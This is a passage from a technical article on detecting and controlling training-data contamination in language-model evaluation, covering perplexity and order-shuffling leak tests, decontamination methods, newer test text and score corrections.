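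Li compared perplexity on three reading-comprehension benchmarks built from Wikipedia passages with perplexity on older Wikipedia articles and on articles created in June and July 2023. Larger models, such as GPT-3 and the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, had clearly lower perplexity on the benchmarks than on the new articles. Li found no such pattern for a sample of MMLU exam papers.

The Wikipedia result is plausible, since both developers had reported training on Wikipedia. But the method assumes that new articles are as easy to predict as old ones, which is probably false. New articles often contain names and facts that no earlier text mentioned, so a model would have higher perplexity on them even if it had never trained on the benchmark passages. On XSum, a benchmark of BBC news stories, LLaMA-30B's perplexity was even lower than on the older BBC articles it had supposedly memorized. Perplexity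 alone can't show whether the benchmark stories had appeared many times in the training data or were inherently easier to predict.

Writing new test items avoids the problem with dates. The Skywork Team (2023), in *Skywork*, a report on a Chinese and English model, proposed a leak test of this kind. OpenCompass' *Data Contamination Assessment*, a page of documentation for an evaluation program, explains how it works on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The researchers had GPT-4 write problems in the same style, then compared models' losses on these with their losses on the original training and test problems. OpenCompass gives these examples (it labels the values "ppl", but some are below 1, so they must be logarithms of perplexity):

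| Model | Training problems | Test problems | New problems | Test minus new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-7B | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.55 | +0.01 |
| Yi-6B | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.78 | 1.33 | 1.20 | +0.13 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.27 | −0.12 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.78 | 1.16 | 1.35 | −0.19 |

Qwen-7B's loss is far lower on GSM8K's training problems than on its test problems, which is strong evidence that the model trained on the training split. Training on that split is legitimate, but it gives the model source overlap with the test. The model's loss is higher on the test problems than on the new ones, so there is no sign that the test itself leaked.

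Aquila2-34B is the most suspect of these models, because its loss is 0.19 lower on the test problems than on the new ones. Qwen-14B's gap of 0.12 is harder to interpret, because Qwen-7B has a gap of about the same size in the other direction, which a leak of the test problems could not have caused. The new problems are in GPT-4's style, which may suit some models better than others, so a small gap is weak evidence of a leak.

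### Does the model prefer the published order?

A benchmark file usually lists its items in a fixed order that carries no meaning. A model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other, but one trained on the file may have learned which item follows which.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) describes a test for whether a model was trained on a benchmark file. The test compares the text's log-probability with the items in their published order to its log-probability with the items shuffled. If the model has not seen the file, the published order is equally likely to hold any rank among the shuffled ones, so the chance that it has a higher log-probability than all of 100 random shuffles is 1 in 101, or just under 1%.

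This simple version can never produce a p-value below about 1% with 100 shuffles. The researchers therefore also divide the file into blocks of neighbouring items. For each block they compute

$$s_i=\ln p(\text{published order})-\text{average of }\ln p(\text{shuffled order})$$

and use a t-test to check whether the average of these differences is above zero. Each item's difficulty largely cancels out, because both terms contain the same items. The test is also insensitive to source overlap, since training on other problems of the same kind doesn't reveal the order of these ones.

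To find out how many copies the test needs, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens that included ten benchmark files.

| Copies in training data | Files | p-values from the block test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.156 to 0.478 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | About 10⁻³⁸ |

In a second run with one to seven copies, the test detected some files at two copies and became fairly reliable at about four. These thresholds apply to a small model and a small corpus. They could be higher or lower for a modern model, because model size and dilution have opposite effects on them.

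Oren and colleagues then tested LLaMA 2, Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL on public benchmarks and found little evidence of leaks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a science exam. If no model had trained on the benchmarks, 31 independent tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time, so they were right to call the result borderline.

The guarantee holds only if the order is arbitrary. Numbered items or neighbouring duplicates would make the published order more likely for any model. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 test files, so they left those files out. The test also misses leaks that don't preserve the order, for example if the developer shuffled the items before training or the items came from separate web pages. It is also of little use for a perplexity test on a single long document, which has no arbitrary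 order to shuffle.

### Does more text of the same kind help?

Models that have already trained on a corpus tend to gain less from further adaptation to it. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use a similar effect as a detector, called CoDeC. It doesn't change the model's weights:

1. Compute the model's average log-probability on one item from the dataset.
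2. Put another randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front of it and compute the log-probability of the original item again.
3. Repeat this for every item and record the share for which the added text made the prediction worse.

With N items and a change in log-probability of Δ for each, the score is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i)<0]$$

Pythia predicted a GSM8K problem about class size better after reading one about ticket prices. GSM8K is newer than the Pile, so its format was probably unfamiliar. But Pythia predicted an arXiv abstract on trapping cold atoms worse after reading a similar physics abstract. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that the model can learn little more from a familiar dataset, and that the extra text disrupts what it has memorized.

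Across 13 models with known training data, the score separated whole datasets that the models had trained on from new ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for plain loss. But the seen and unseen datasets were different kinds of text, which makes this result less conclusive than it looks. For the models trained on the Pile, the seen data included Wikipedia and code, while the unseen data included recent exam questions, a meeting transcript and a computer log file. When the researchers fine-tuned models on datasets that had been new to them, scores rose above 90%. This is better evidence because it compares scores for the same text before and after exposure.

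However, the score seems to detect mainly source overlap. After fine-tuning on some MMLU questions, Pythia also had a high score on MMLU questions it had never seen. In OLMo 7B, the scores were near their final values after about 2% of training, when the model can't have seen most of the documents it was later tested on. Zawalski and colleagues themselves warn that a high score does not prove the dataset was in the training corpus.

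The score can also be high for unrelated reasons. Some unseen datasets scored up to 60%, either because they resembled the training data or because their items had so little in common that seeing one didn't help the model predict another. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored above 99% on every dataset. Its training for chat and reasoning had apparently made it so bad at continuing plain text that it kept predicting the end of the passage and the start of a conversation.

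### Is a small adaptation gain evidence of exposure?

A small gain from fine-tuning or test-time training is weak evidence of source overlap and almost no evidence about text overlap. Unhelpful neighbours, an unsuitable learning rate or a large model can also keep the gain small, and a model can still gain from a corpus it has already trained on.

The evidence is better if the outsider tests several models on the same text, including one too old to have been trained on it. Zawalski and colleagues also recommend reading their scores this way. If every model gains little, the text or the method is probably responsible. If only one does, and the models are of similar size, exposure becomes a more likely explanation.

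Testing several learning rates should help too. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned models on familiar and unfamiliar datasets and found that even small updates soon made predictions worse on the familiar ones, while predictions on the unfamiliar ones improved even at very high learning rates. A model's failure to improve at any reasonable learning rate is therefore a stronger reason to suspect overlap than its failure at a single rate.

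### What a negative result means

A test that finds nothing may have had too little data to find anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of items m that an auditor has to test:

$$m\approx\left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha\,e}\right)^2$$

Here α is the share of the items that leaked, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. The constant is set for an 80% chance of detecting the leak with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

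The earlier results for book passages in the 8B *HUBBLE* model give a sense of scale. If the losses were normally distributed, with the same spread for seen and unseen passages, their AUCs would correspond to these sample sizes:

| Copies of each leaked passage | AUC | Passages needed if all leaked | Passages needed if a tenth leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 320 | 32,000 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 160 | 16,000 |
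| 16 | 0.732 | 8 | 810 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1 | 44 |

The small numbers are only rough, because sample sizes from this formula failed in all nine cases that Shihab and colleagues checked directly. The formula also assumes that the auditor has unseen passages of the same kind for comparison. But these errors are far too small to explain the contrast between the top and bottom rows. If a tenth of the passages in a 1,000-passage audit had leaked, the audit would easily detect the leak if each leaked passage appeared 64 times in the training corpus, and would almost certainly miss it if each appeared once.

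Audits often produce both false positives and false negatives. Shihab and colleagues cite a study by Zarzecki and colleagues of 25 models, in which only 201 of 335 audits (60%) were correct.

### What an outsider can claim

Heavy text overlap is often detectable. If a benchmark's examples are in an arbitrary order, and a model assigns much higher probability to that order than to shuffled ones, its training data almost certainly included the benchmark file. A model that can continue a long, unusual passage word for word has very probably trained on it or on a copy. Fu and colleagues point out that such recall usually requires repeated exposure, so a model that fails to reproduce a passage may still have trained on it.

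An outsider usually can't prove source overlap from a model's scores. Low perplexity, a high CoDeC score and a small adaptation gain all suggest that a model was trained on a lot of similar text, but that text could have come from a different collection. A model that predicts new court opinions unusually well may have been trained on the Pile's collection, on a legal publisher's website or on opinions quoted across the web. The developer's list of sources, where one exists, is much better evidence.

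## How can a comparison be designed so that overlap does not decide it?

A researcher who can't find out what a model was trained on may still be able to design a comparison that is less affected by overlap. Only the developer can use some controls, such as cleaning the training data, but anyone can use others, such as choosing newer test text. Most controls address only one kind of overlap.

| Control | Text overlap | Source overlap | Main cost |
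|---|---|---|---|
| Remove matches from the training data | Mostly removed | Remains | Only possible before training |
| Test on text written after training | Mostly removed | Remains | Needs new text regularly |
| Give every model the same extra training | Remains | Reduced | Changes what the test measures |
| Plant known examples and correct the score | Estimated and subtracted | Remains | Only possible during training |
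| Train matched models with and without the source | Remains unless also removed | Measured | At least two pretraining runs |

### Removing matches from the training data

The usual protection against text overlap is decontamination, which means removing from the training data whatever matches the test set. Magnusson and colleagues did this for the six corpora in their Paloma experiment:

1. Split the text into paragraphs at line breaks, and use a Bloom filter to find training paragraphs that exactly match a test paragraph.
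2. Ignore paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens and those made up only of punctuation, spaces and emoji, because they often match by coincidence.
3. Remove every training document that contains at least one matching paragraph.

The procedure needs only a fixed number of hash operations per paragraph, so it is cheap enough for corpora of trillions of tokens. It removed very different shares of the six corpora:

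| Corpus | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| mC4-en | 0.002% |
| C4 | 0.010% |
| Dolma | 0.062% |
| RedPajama | 0.099% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.733% |
| The Pile | 2.753% |

Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the Pile's removal rate is high because its creators deliberately included some sources several times. The procedure removes every copy, so the high rate doesn't necessarily mean that more of the test set had leaked into the Pile.

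This cleaning does not remove source overlap. The Pile model still trained on many scientific papers, so it kept its advantage on new ones. Some text overlap also remains, because only exact paragraph matches count. If the council sentence from the earlier example were a paragraph of its own, a training document with "Monday" in place of "Tuesday" would stay in the corpus. So would a document that quoted only half of a long test paragraph.

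Code was exempt from the cleaning, so all six models may have trained on some of Paloma's test code.

Removing whole documents also has a drawback. If a test text quotes a paragraph of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream", the procedure removes the speech itself from the training data. Magnusson and colleagues accept such losses in controlled research but advise caution with models meant for public use. They removed whole documents because cutting out only the matching paragraphs would leave gaps in the documents.

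*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a gentler rule. It splits a document at each match and discards the whole document only after more than ten splits. It also ignores n-grams that occur more than 10,000 times in the corpus, to keep common phrases. This exemption is risky for perplexity because a model is most likely to memorize the passages that occur most often. For example, it would cover the wedding-decoration passage in C4, which has 61,036 copies.

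Decontamination has to work before training starts. OpenAI tried to remove text that overlapped with its test sets from GPT-3's training data, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that a bug left some of the overlap in place and that retraining would have cost too much. The comparison is also fair only if every developer decontaminates, because one who does so carefully will report a higher perplexity than an equally good competitor who doesn't.

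### What recent open models remove

Developers of open models now commonly check their training data for overlap with benchmarks, but mainly with question-answering, mathematics and coding benchmarks. Anyone measuring perplexity has to find out whether the developers also searched it for the evaluation text.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes searching all the training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks. The developers then removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. The highest contamination rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents. That is reassuring for the 18 published scores, but anyone who tests the models on one of the other 190 benchmarks can't assume that the developers removed its matches from the training data.

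*Olmo 3* focuses on removing benchmark matches from the later stages of training, because earlier studies suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end. It also compares two matched models, each trained on 100 billion tokens of late-stage data, one with the benchmark matches removed and one with them left in. Removing the matches substantially lowered scores on some tests, including the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, and made no difference on others. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the model trained on the cleaned data did better, even though the uncleaned data contained the complete benchmark. *Olmo 3* cites another team's explanation that the leaked problems were in a different format from the one used in the evaluation.

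A format mismatch might hide a leak less well from a perplexity test, because that test also scores the wording of the problems. The DROP result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The cleaning removed the benchmark's training examples as well as its test examples, over 60,000 of them, so it removed text overlap and some source overlap together. As the developers note, the score may have fallen because the model had memorized less of the test or because it had less practice on similar questions.

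*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) studies a filter for choosing training documents. The filter had beaten random selection by 4.13 percentage points on a set of benchmarks. To check whether overlap explained this lead, the researchers removed every training document that shared a 13-gram with the benchmarks, which was 0.13% of the total, and retrained the models from scratch. The lead shrank to 3.40 points, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. In a separate check, they left the training data unchanged and removed the overlapping test items.

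They conclude that contamination can't explain the filter's advantage. That is convincing for verbatim copies, but the paper uses the same benchmarks as the target for selecting training text. The filter may well favour documents that resemble them, and removing shared 13-grams would not change that. A 13-gram search also can't rule out reworded copies, a limitation that *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a paper on synthetic textbooks, states for its own search.

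Retraining is expensive, but the check can be done with a small model. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a corpus of translated web text, researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with and without the flagged documents. One could also compare the perplexity of those two models. Larger models memorize more from each exposure, though, so finding no difference at that size would not guarantee that a large model would show none.

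### Dropping a leaked test

If nobody can clean the training data, an evaluator can discard the test. OpenAI dropped the four leaked Wikipedia-based tests from its GPT-3 evaluation, along with the One Billion Word Benchmark, much of which was in the training data.

The remaining test was Penn Treebank, which consists of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989. Its text is already split into words, and a placeholder replaces the uncommon ones. Dropping the leaked tests avoided several misleading numbers but left OpenAI with a narrow measure of how well GPT-3 predicts text, since a low perplexity on old financial news is weak evidence that the model predicts encyclopedia articles or code well.

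### Testing on text written after training

A model can't have trained on text written after its training data was collected. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore tested RETRO on newer Wikipedia articles, and other researchers have since built benchmarks from newer text.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collected 7,000 texts from July 2026, 500 in each of 14 categories of fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. They shortened each text to at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, so that all models received the same passage. They then scored 80 base models, which are models without further training to follow instructions. Their measure is the compression rate, the size of the text if a program compressed it using the model's predictions, as a percentage of its original size. It is bits per byte in another unit:

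$$\text{compression rate} = 100\times\frac{\text{bits per byte}}{8}$$

The best overall score, 6.00%, therefore corresponds to 0.48 bits per byte.

New text greatly reduces text overlap but leaves source overlap in place. Two models of about 8 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, show why this matters:

| Text from July 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| News | 8.01% | 8.61% |
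| English fiction | 9.89% | 10.21% |
| Mathematics papers | 6.36% | 6.15% |
| C++ code | 3.94% | 3.63% |
| All 14 categories | 6.79% | 6.80% |

The two models are practically tied overall, but a benchmark would favour Llama if it contained only news and Qwen if it contained only code, most likely because their developers used different mixtures of training text. The choice of categories can therefore decide a close comparison even if none of the test passages were in either model's training data.

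Tan and colleagues acknowledge that new text may still overlap with training data. Developers don't always state when their data collection ended, and a text published in July may have appeared elsewhere earlier. Later models can also train on the benchmark's public texts, so someone who reuses the July 2026 collection in 2028 will have to check for overlap again.

A recently published document can still contain old wording. *Nacrith* (2026), a paper on text compression, uses a British government report from October 2025 to test a system based on a language model released a year earlier. The paper treats the report as certainly absent from the training data. But the report has earlier editions, and official reports often reuse their explanations of methods, so the model may have trained on some of its passages.

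The system needed 0.723 bits per byte for this report and 0.918 for an old literary text that is a standard compression test. The paper takes this as confirmation that memorization isn't the main reason for good scores on standard tests, but the evidence is weak because, as the paper also suggests, government prose may be easier to predict. A model could have memorized part of the literary text and still need more bits per byte for it than for the report.

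The same paper includes a more robust comparison with FineZip, a competing compressor that used exactly the same language model. FineZip produced a file of 40,747 bytes, and Nacrith produced one of 30,171. The model's earlier exposure to the text can't explain this difference, since both systems had it. When a study tests a method built around a model, keeping the model fixed removes differences in pretraining from the comparison. The result may still depend on which model the researchers chose, as the experiments on test-time training showed.

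### Unequal cutoffs and changing topics

A text newer than every model in a comparison may still be closer in time to one model's training data than to another's. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by scoring 14 models on texts collected for every month from January 2017 to November 2023. LLaMA's training data mostly ended in 2020, while Llama 2's ended in September 2022.

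LLaMA and Llama 2 predicted BBC news articles about equally well for articles published until early 2020. On later articles, LLaMA's predictions became much worse, while Llama 2's held steady until September 2022 and then declined. Llama 2 predicted the articles from 2021 about as well as earlier ones, so those articles can't have been much harder in themselves. The gap that opened between the models after 2020 must therefore come largely from their training data. But we can't tell from the scores whether Llama 2 trained on those very articles or only on other reports of the same events.

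Comparing the models on news from 2023 would have avoided most text overlap. Llama 2 would still have had an advantage because its training data covered events up to late 2022, and this would confound a comparison of the two designs.

Models go out of date faster on some sources than on others. Li and colleagues found that models predicted new arXiv papers well but had trouble with new code and news. The cutoff is also only one influence on the score. In the July 2026 results from Tan and colleagues, Llama 2 13B scored 7.99% on news, better than Qwen3 14B's 8.35%, although Llama 2's training data ended almost four years before the articles appeared. An evaluator should therefore publish results by source and by month. If one model's lead is large just after its cutoff and shrinks as the test text gets newer, recent knowledge probably explains part of that lead.

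Collecting documents by date doesn't always produce new text. Li and colleagues saved a monthly version of each of 500 Wikipedia articles. The articles' average length grew only from 55,000 characters in 2017 to 61,000 in 2023, so the later versions probably contained much old text. For code, the researchers used a stricter rule and included only files that were new or more than half changed.

Text from recent years has another problem, because language models wrote some of it. A model writes by choosing words it assigns a high probability, so it tends to have low perplexity on its own output. The same is probably true, to a lesser degree, of models trained on that output. If one developer's model wrote many of the web pages in a test set, that developer's models gain an advantage even if they never trained on those pages. The curation steps that Tan and colleagues describe remove short,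 garbled and duplicated texts but don't include a check for machine writing. Evaluators could reduce the problem by using sources with known human authors, though these are becoming harder to find.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Another approach is to fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing their scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They argue that one family of models may look superior to another only because its developers trained it on more data resembling the test.

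In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training data for five passes, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They used Kendall's τ to measure how similarly different tests ranked the models. It is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings agree on every pair, and 0 means they agree on half.

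The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, that means two benchmarks agreed on 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Differences in preparation had evidently caused much of the disagreement.

They also measured bits per byte on Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv text from 2025, which was newer than all the models. Each collection had its own training, validation and test splits, so they could again compare the models before and after fine-tuning. They left out some Gemma models because their software gave unreliable perplexities for them.

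| Rankings compared | Average τ before fine-tuning | Average τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on one text source and on another | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity and a benchmark | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The perplexity rankings already agreed well before fine-tuning, but this does not show that differences in source overlap hardly matter for perplexity on new text. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and size alone puts most pairs in the same order on any text. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which are the same size, swap places between news and code. At a τ of 0.76, the rankings also put about one pair in eight in opposite orders.

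For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted benchmark performance afterward well, with an average τ of 0.78. For models trained to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues explain that this training tends to improve benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text. A perplexity comparison that mixes the two kinds of model can therefore mislead even without overlap.

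Fine-tuning reduces differences in source overlap but is unlikely to remove them. Training on 80% of the Wikipedia collection, about 2,700 articles, can teach a model the format and style but can't replace exposure to the whole encyclopedia. Text overlap needs a separate control, because a model that has memorized the test may keep part of its advantage through fine-tuning. If fine-tuning makes the model forget the test, as happened to the models with many leaked copies of MATH, its score may get worse while its general ability improves. The 2025 texts protected the perplexity part of the study from this problem.

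The main objection is that the method measures a model's potential, whereas many people want to know how good it is as released. Someone who will use a model unchanged has no reason to correct for its earlier training. Zhang and colleagues agree that direct testing is right for this purpose and recommend their method as a complement, especially for choosing a model to adapt. The method also requires fine-tuning access, which some companies don't offer, and it is laborious, with the benchmark part of the study alone taking 1,464 fine-tuned models.

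### A version without a training set

The result can depend on the data used to prepare a model. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on which dataset was used.

One proposed alternative uses the test questions themselves. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected format. It then answers each of the other questions several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that agree with the majority, without ever giving the model the correct ones. Accuracy varied by less than 1% across three different choices of the first question.

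Before this preparation, models that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning from a base model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math family outscored that base model by an average of 27 percentage points. After it, the base model nearly matched them. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task.

The method doesn't carry over to perplexity, because the test text is both the input and the prediction target. The closest legitimate equivalent is dynamic evaluation, in which the model trains only on passages that the evaluator has already scored.

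### Correcting the score afterwards

The remaining control is to assume that some test items will leak and try to subtract the effect. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers plant some test items in the training data, at random and in known numbers. Developers can then use the model's behavior on items it has certainly seen to judge the others.

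The correction relies on two predictions for every test item. One is the probability that the item leaked, which comes from a score such as the model's loss. The planted items show how to convert the score into a probability. The other is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without a leak, which comes mainly from how other models do on the item. Wei and colleagues compare four ways of estimating the true accuracy:

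- The naive estimate is the ordinary share of correct answers, with no correction.
- The weighted estimate counts an item less the more likely it is to have leaked.
- The imputed estimate ignores the model's actual answers and averages the predicted probabilities of a correct answer.
- The combined estimate relies on the actual answer if an item is probably clean and on the prediction if it probably leaked.

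Suppose the model correctly answers an item that has an 80% chance of having leaked, and the model would have had a 30% chance of answering correctly without a leak. The combined estimate gives this answer 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 points instead of 1.

Wei and colleagues tested the estimates on the *HUBBLE* models, whose uncontaminated counterparts show what accuracy would have been without leaks. In each trial, 30% of 500 test items had leaked. The weighted estimate worked well when the leaks were random but failed when mostly hard items had leaked, because discounting them left a test that was too easy. The combined estimate did best in many conditions.

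About ten planted items were enough to calibrate the leak predictor, and planted Wikipedia passages often worked for other tests. Predicting correct answers took far more data. The simulation removed the error from random differences between two training runs, so results would probably be less accurate in practice.

To apply the correction to perplexity, the developer would have to predict each passage's loss without exposure, instead of the chance of a correct answer, and weight each passage by its token count. The leak predictor could not rely on the model's own loss alone, because it would then discount passages that are merely easy and make the corrected perplexity too high. The loss of a similar model that never trained on the passages would help both to predict the loss without exposure and to detect leaks.

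If the corpus is open, there is a simpler possibility. A search shows how often each test passage occurs in the training data, and planted passages show how much a given number of copies lowers the loss. The earlier formula for the effect of overlap then becomes a correction:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{observed}} + \sum_k f_k\,d_k$$

Here f_k is the share of test tokens in passages that occur k times in the training data, and d_k is the average fall in loss for planted passages with k copies. Suppose the observed loss is 2.50 nats, 3% of the tokens are in passages that occur once (d = 0.04), and 1% are in passages that occur 64 times (d = 1.5). The correction is 0.0012 + 0.015 = 0.0162 nats, which raises perplexity from 12.18 to 12.38.

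This works only if the planted passages resemble the leaked ones in kind, length and position in training. It also misses whatever the search misses, including reworded copies. A small error matters more here than in a test of accuracy, because misjudging the average loss by 0.05 nats changes perplexity by about 5%.

### A two-by-two design for adaptation studies

None of these controls directly measures how much a model's earlier exposure to a corpus reduces the benefit of adapting to it, which is the question test-time training raises. GPT-2 Large and GPT-Neo differ in size, input length and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of exposure. The following design could isolate it. It is a proposal that combines controls from several of the studies above.

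1. Choose a source, such as court opinions, and set aside some of its documents for validation and testing.
2. Train two models with the same architecture, size, tokenizer and number of training tokens. Include the source in one model's corpus and replace it with other text in the other's.
3. Remove matches with the test documents from both corpora and from the text used for adaptation, including any retrieval database.
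4. Measure both models' bits per byte on the test documents.
5. Adapt both models with the same method and text, choosing the best learning rate for each on the validation documents, and measure them again.

The result is the difference between the two gains:

$$D = (B_{\text{without}} - A_{\text{without}}) - (B_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{with}})$$

B is the score before adaptation and A the score after it, for the models trained with and without the source. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

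| Bits per byte (invented figures) | Before adaptation | After adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the source | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Model trained with the source | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Exposure to the source reduced the gain from adaptation by 0.15 bits per byte. The bottom row shows the same difference, since pretraining on the source gave an advantage of 0.25 bits per byte before adaptation and 0.10 after it. Adaptation therefore made up for 60% of the missing exposure. Adaptation still helped the exposed model a little, which a single average over both models would hide.

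Because step 3 removes most text overlap, D mainly measures the effect of source overlap. To measure the effect of text overlap too, the researchers could add a random half of the test documents to the training data of the model that has the source. They would exclude the added half from the main comparison, then compare that model's gains on the two halves.

Two further checks would make the result more trustworthy. The first is to repeat the comparison on a source that neither model trained on, with suitable adaptation text. D should be close to zero there, and if it isn't, the models differ in something besides their exposure to the chosen source. The second is to train each model more than once, since a single pair can't show how much D varies by chance. Full pretraining is expensive, so researchers could instead continue training one partly trained model with and without the source.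 This might overstate the effect, because recent training data affects a model's predictions more than earlier data does.

Paloma's six matched models could supply part of this design without new pretraining. Three of their corpora (the Pile, Dolma and RedPajama) include Wikipedia as a separate source, while the other three contain only filtered web pages. Paloma has almost 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text for validation and testing, in 49 domains. Researchers could take other Wikipedia articles, remove matches with the test text, adapt all six models to what remains, and compare the average gains of the two groups.

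The comparison would be only approximate, because the two groups' training data also differs in books, code and scientific papers, and because web pages often copy from Wikipedia, so the second group has had some exposure to it. But each group has three models, and the variation within the groups would give a first idea of whether the difference between them is larger than the other differences in training data would produce.
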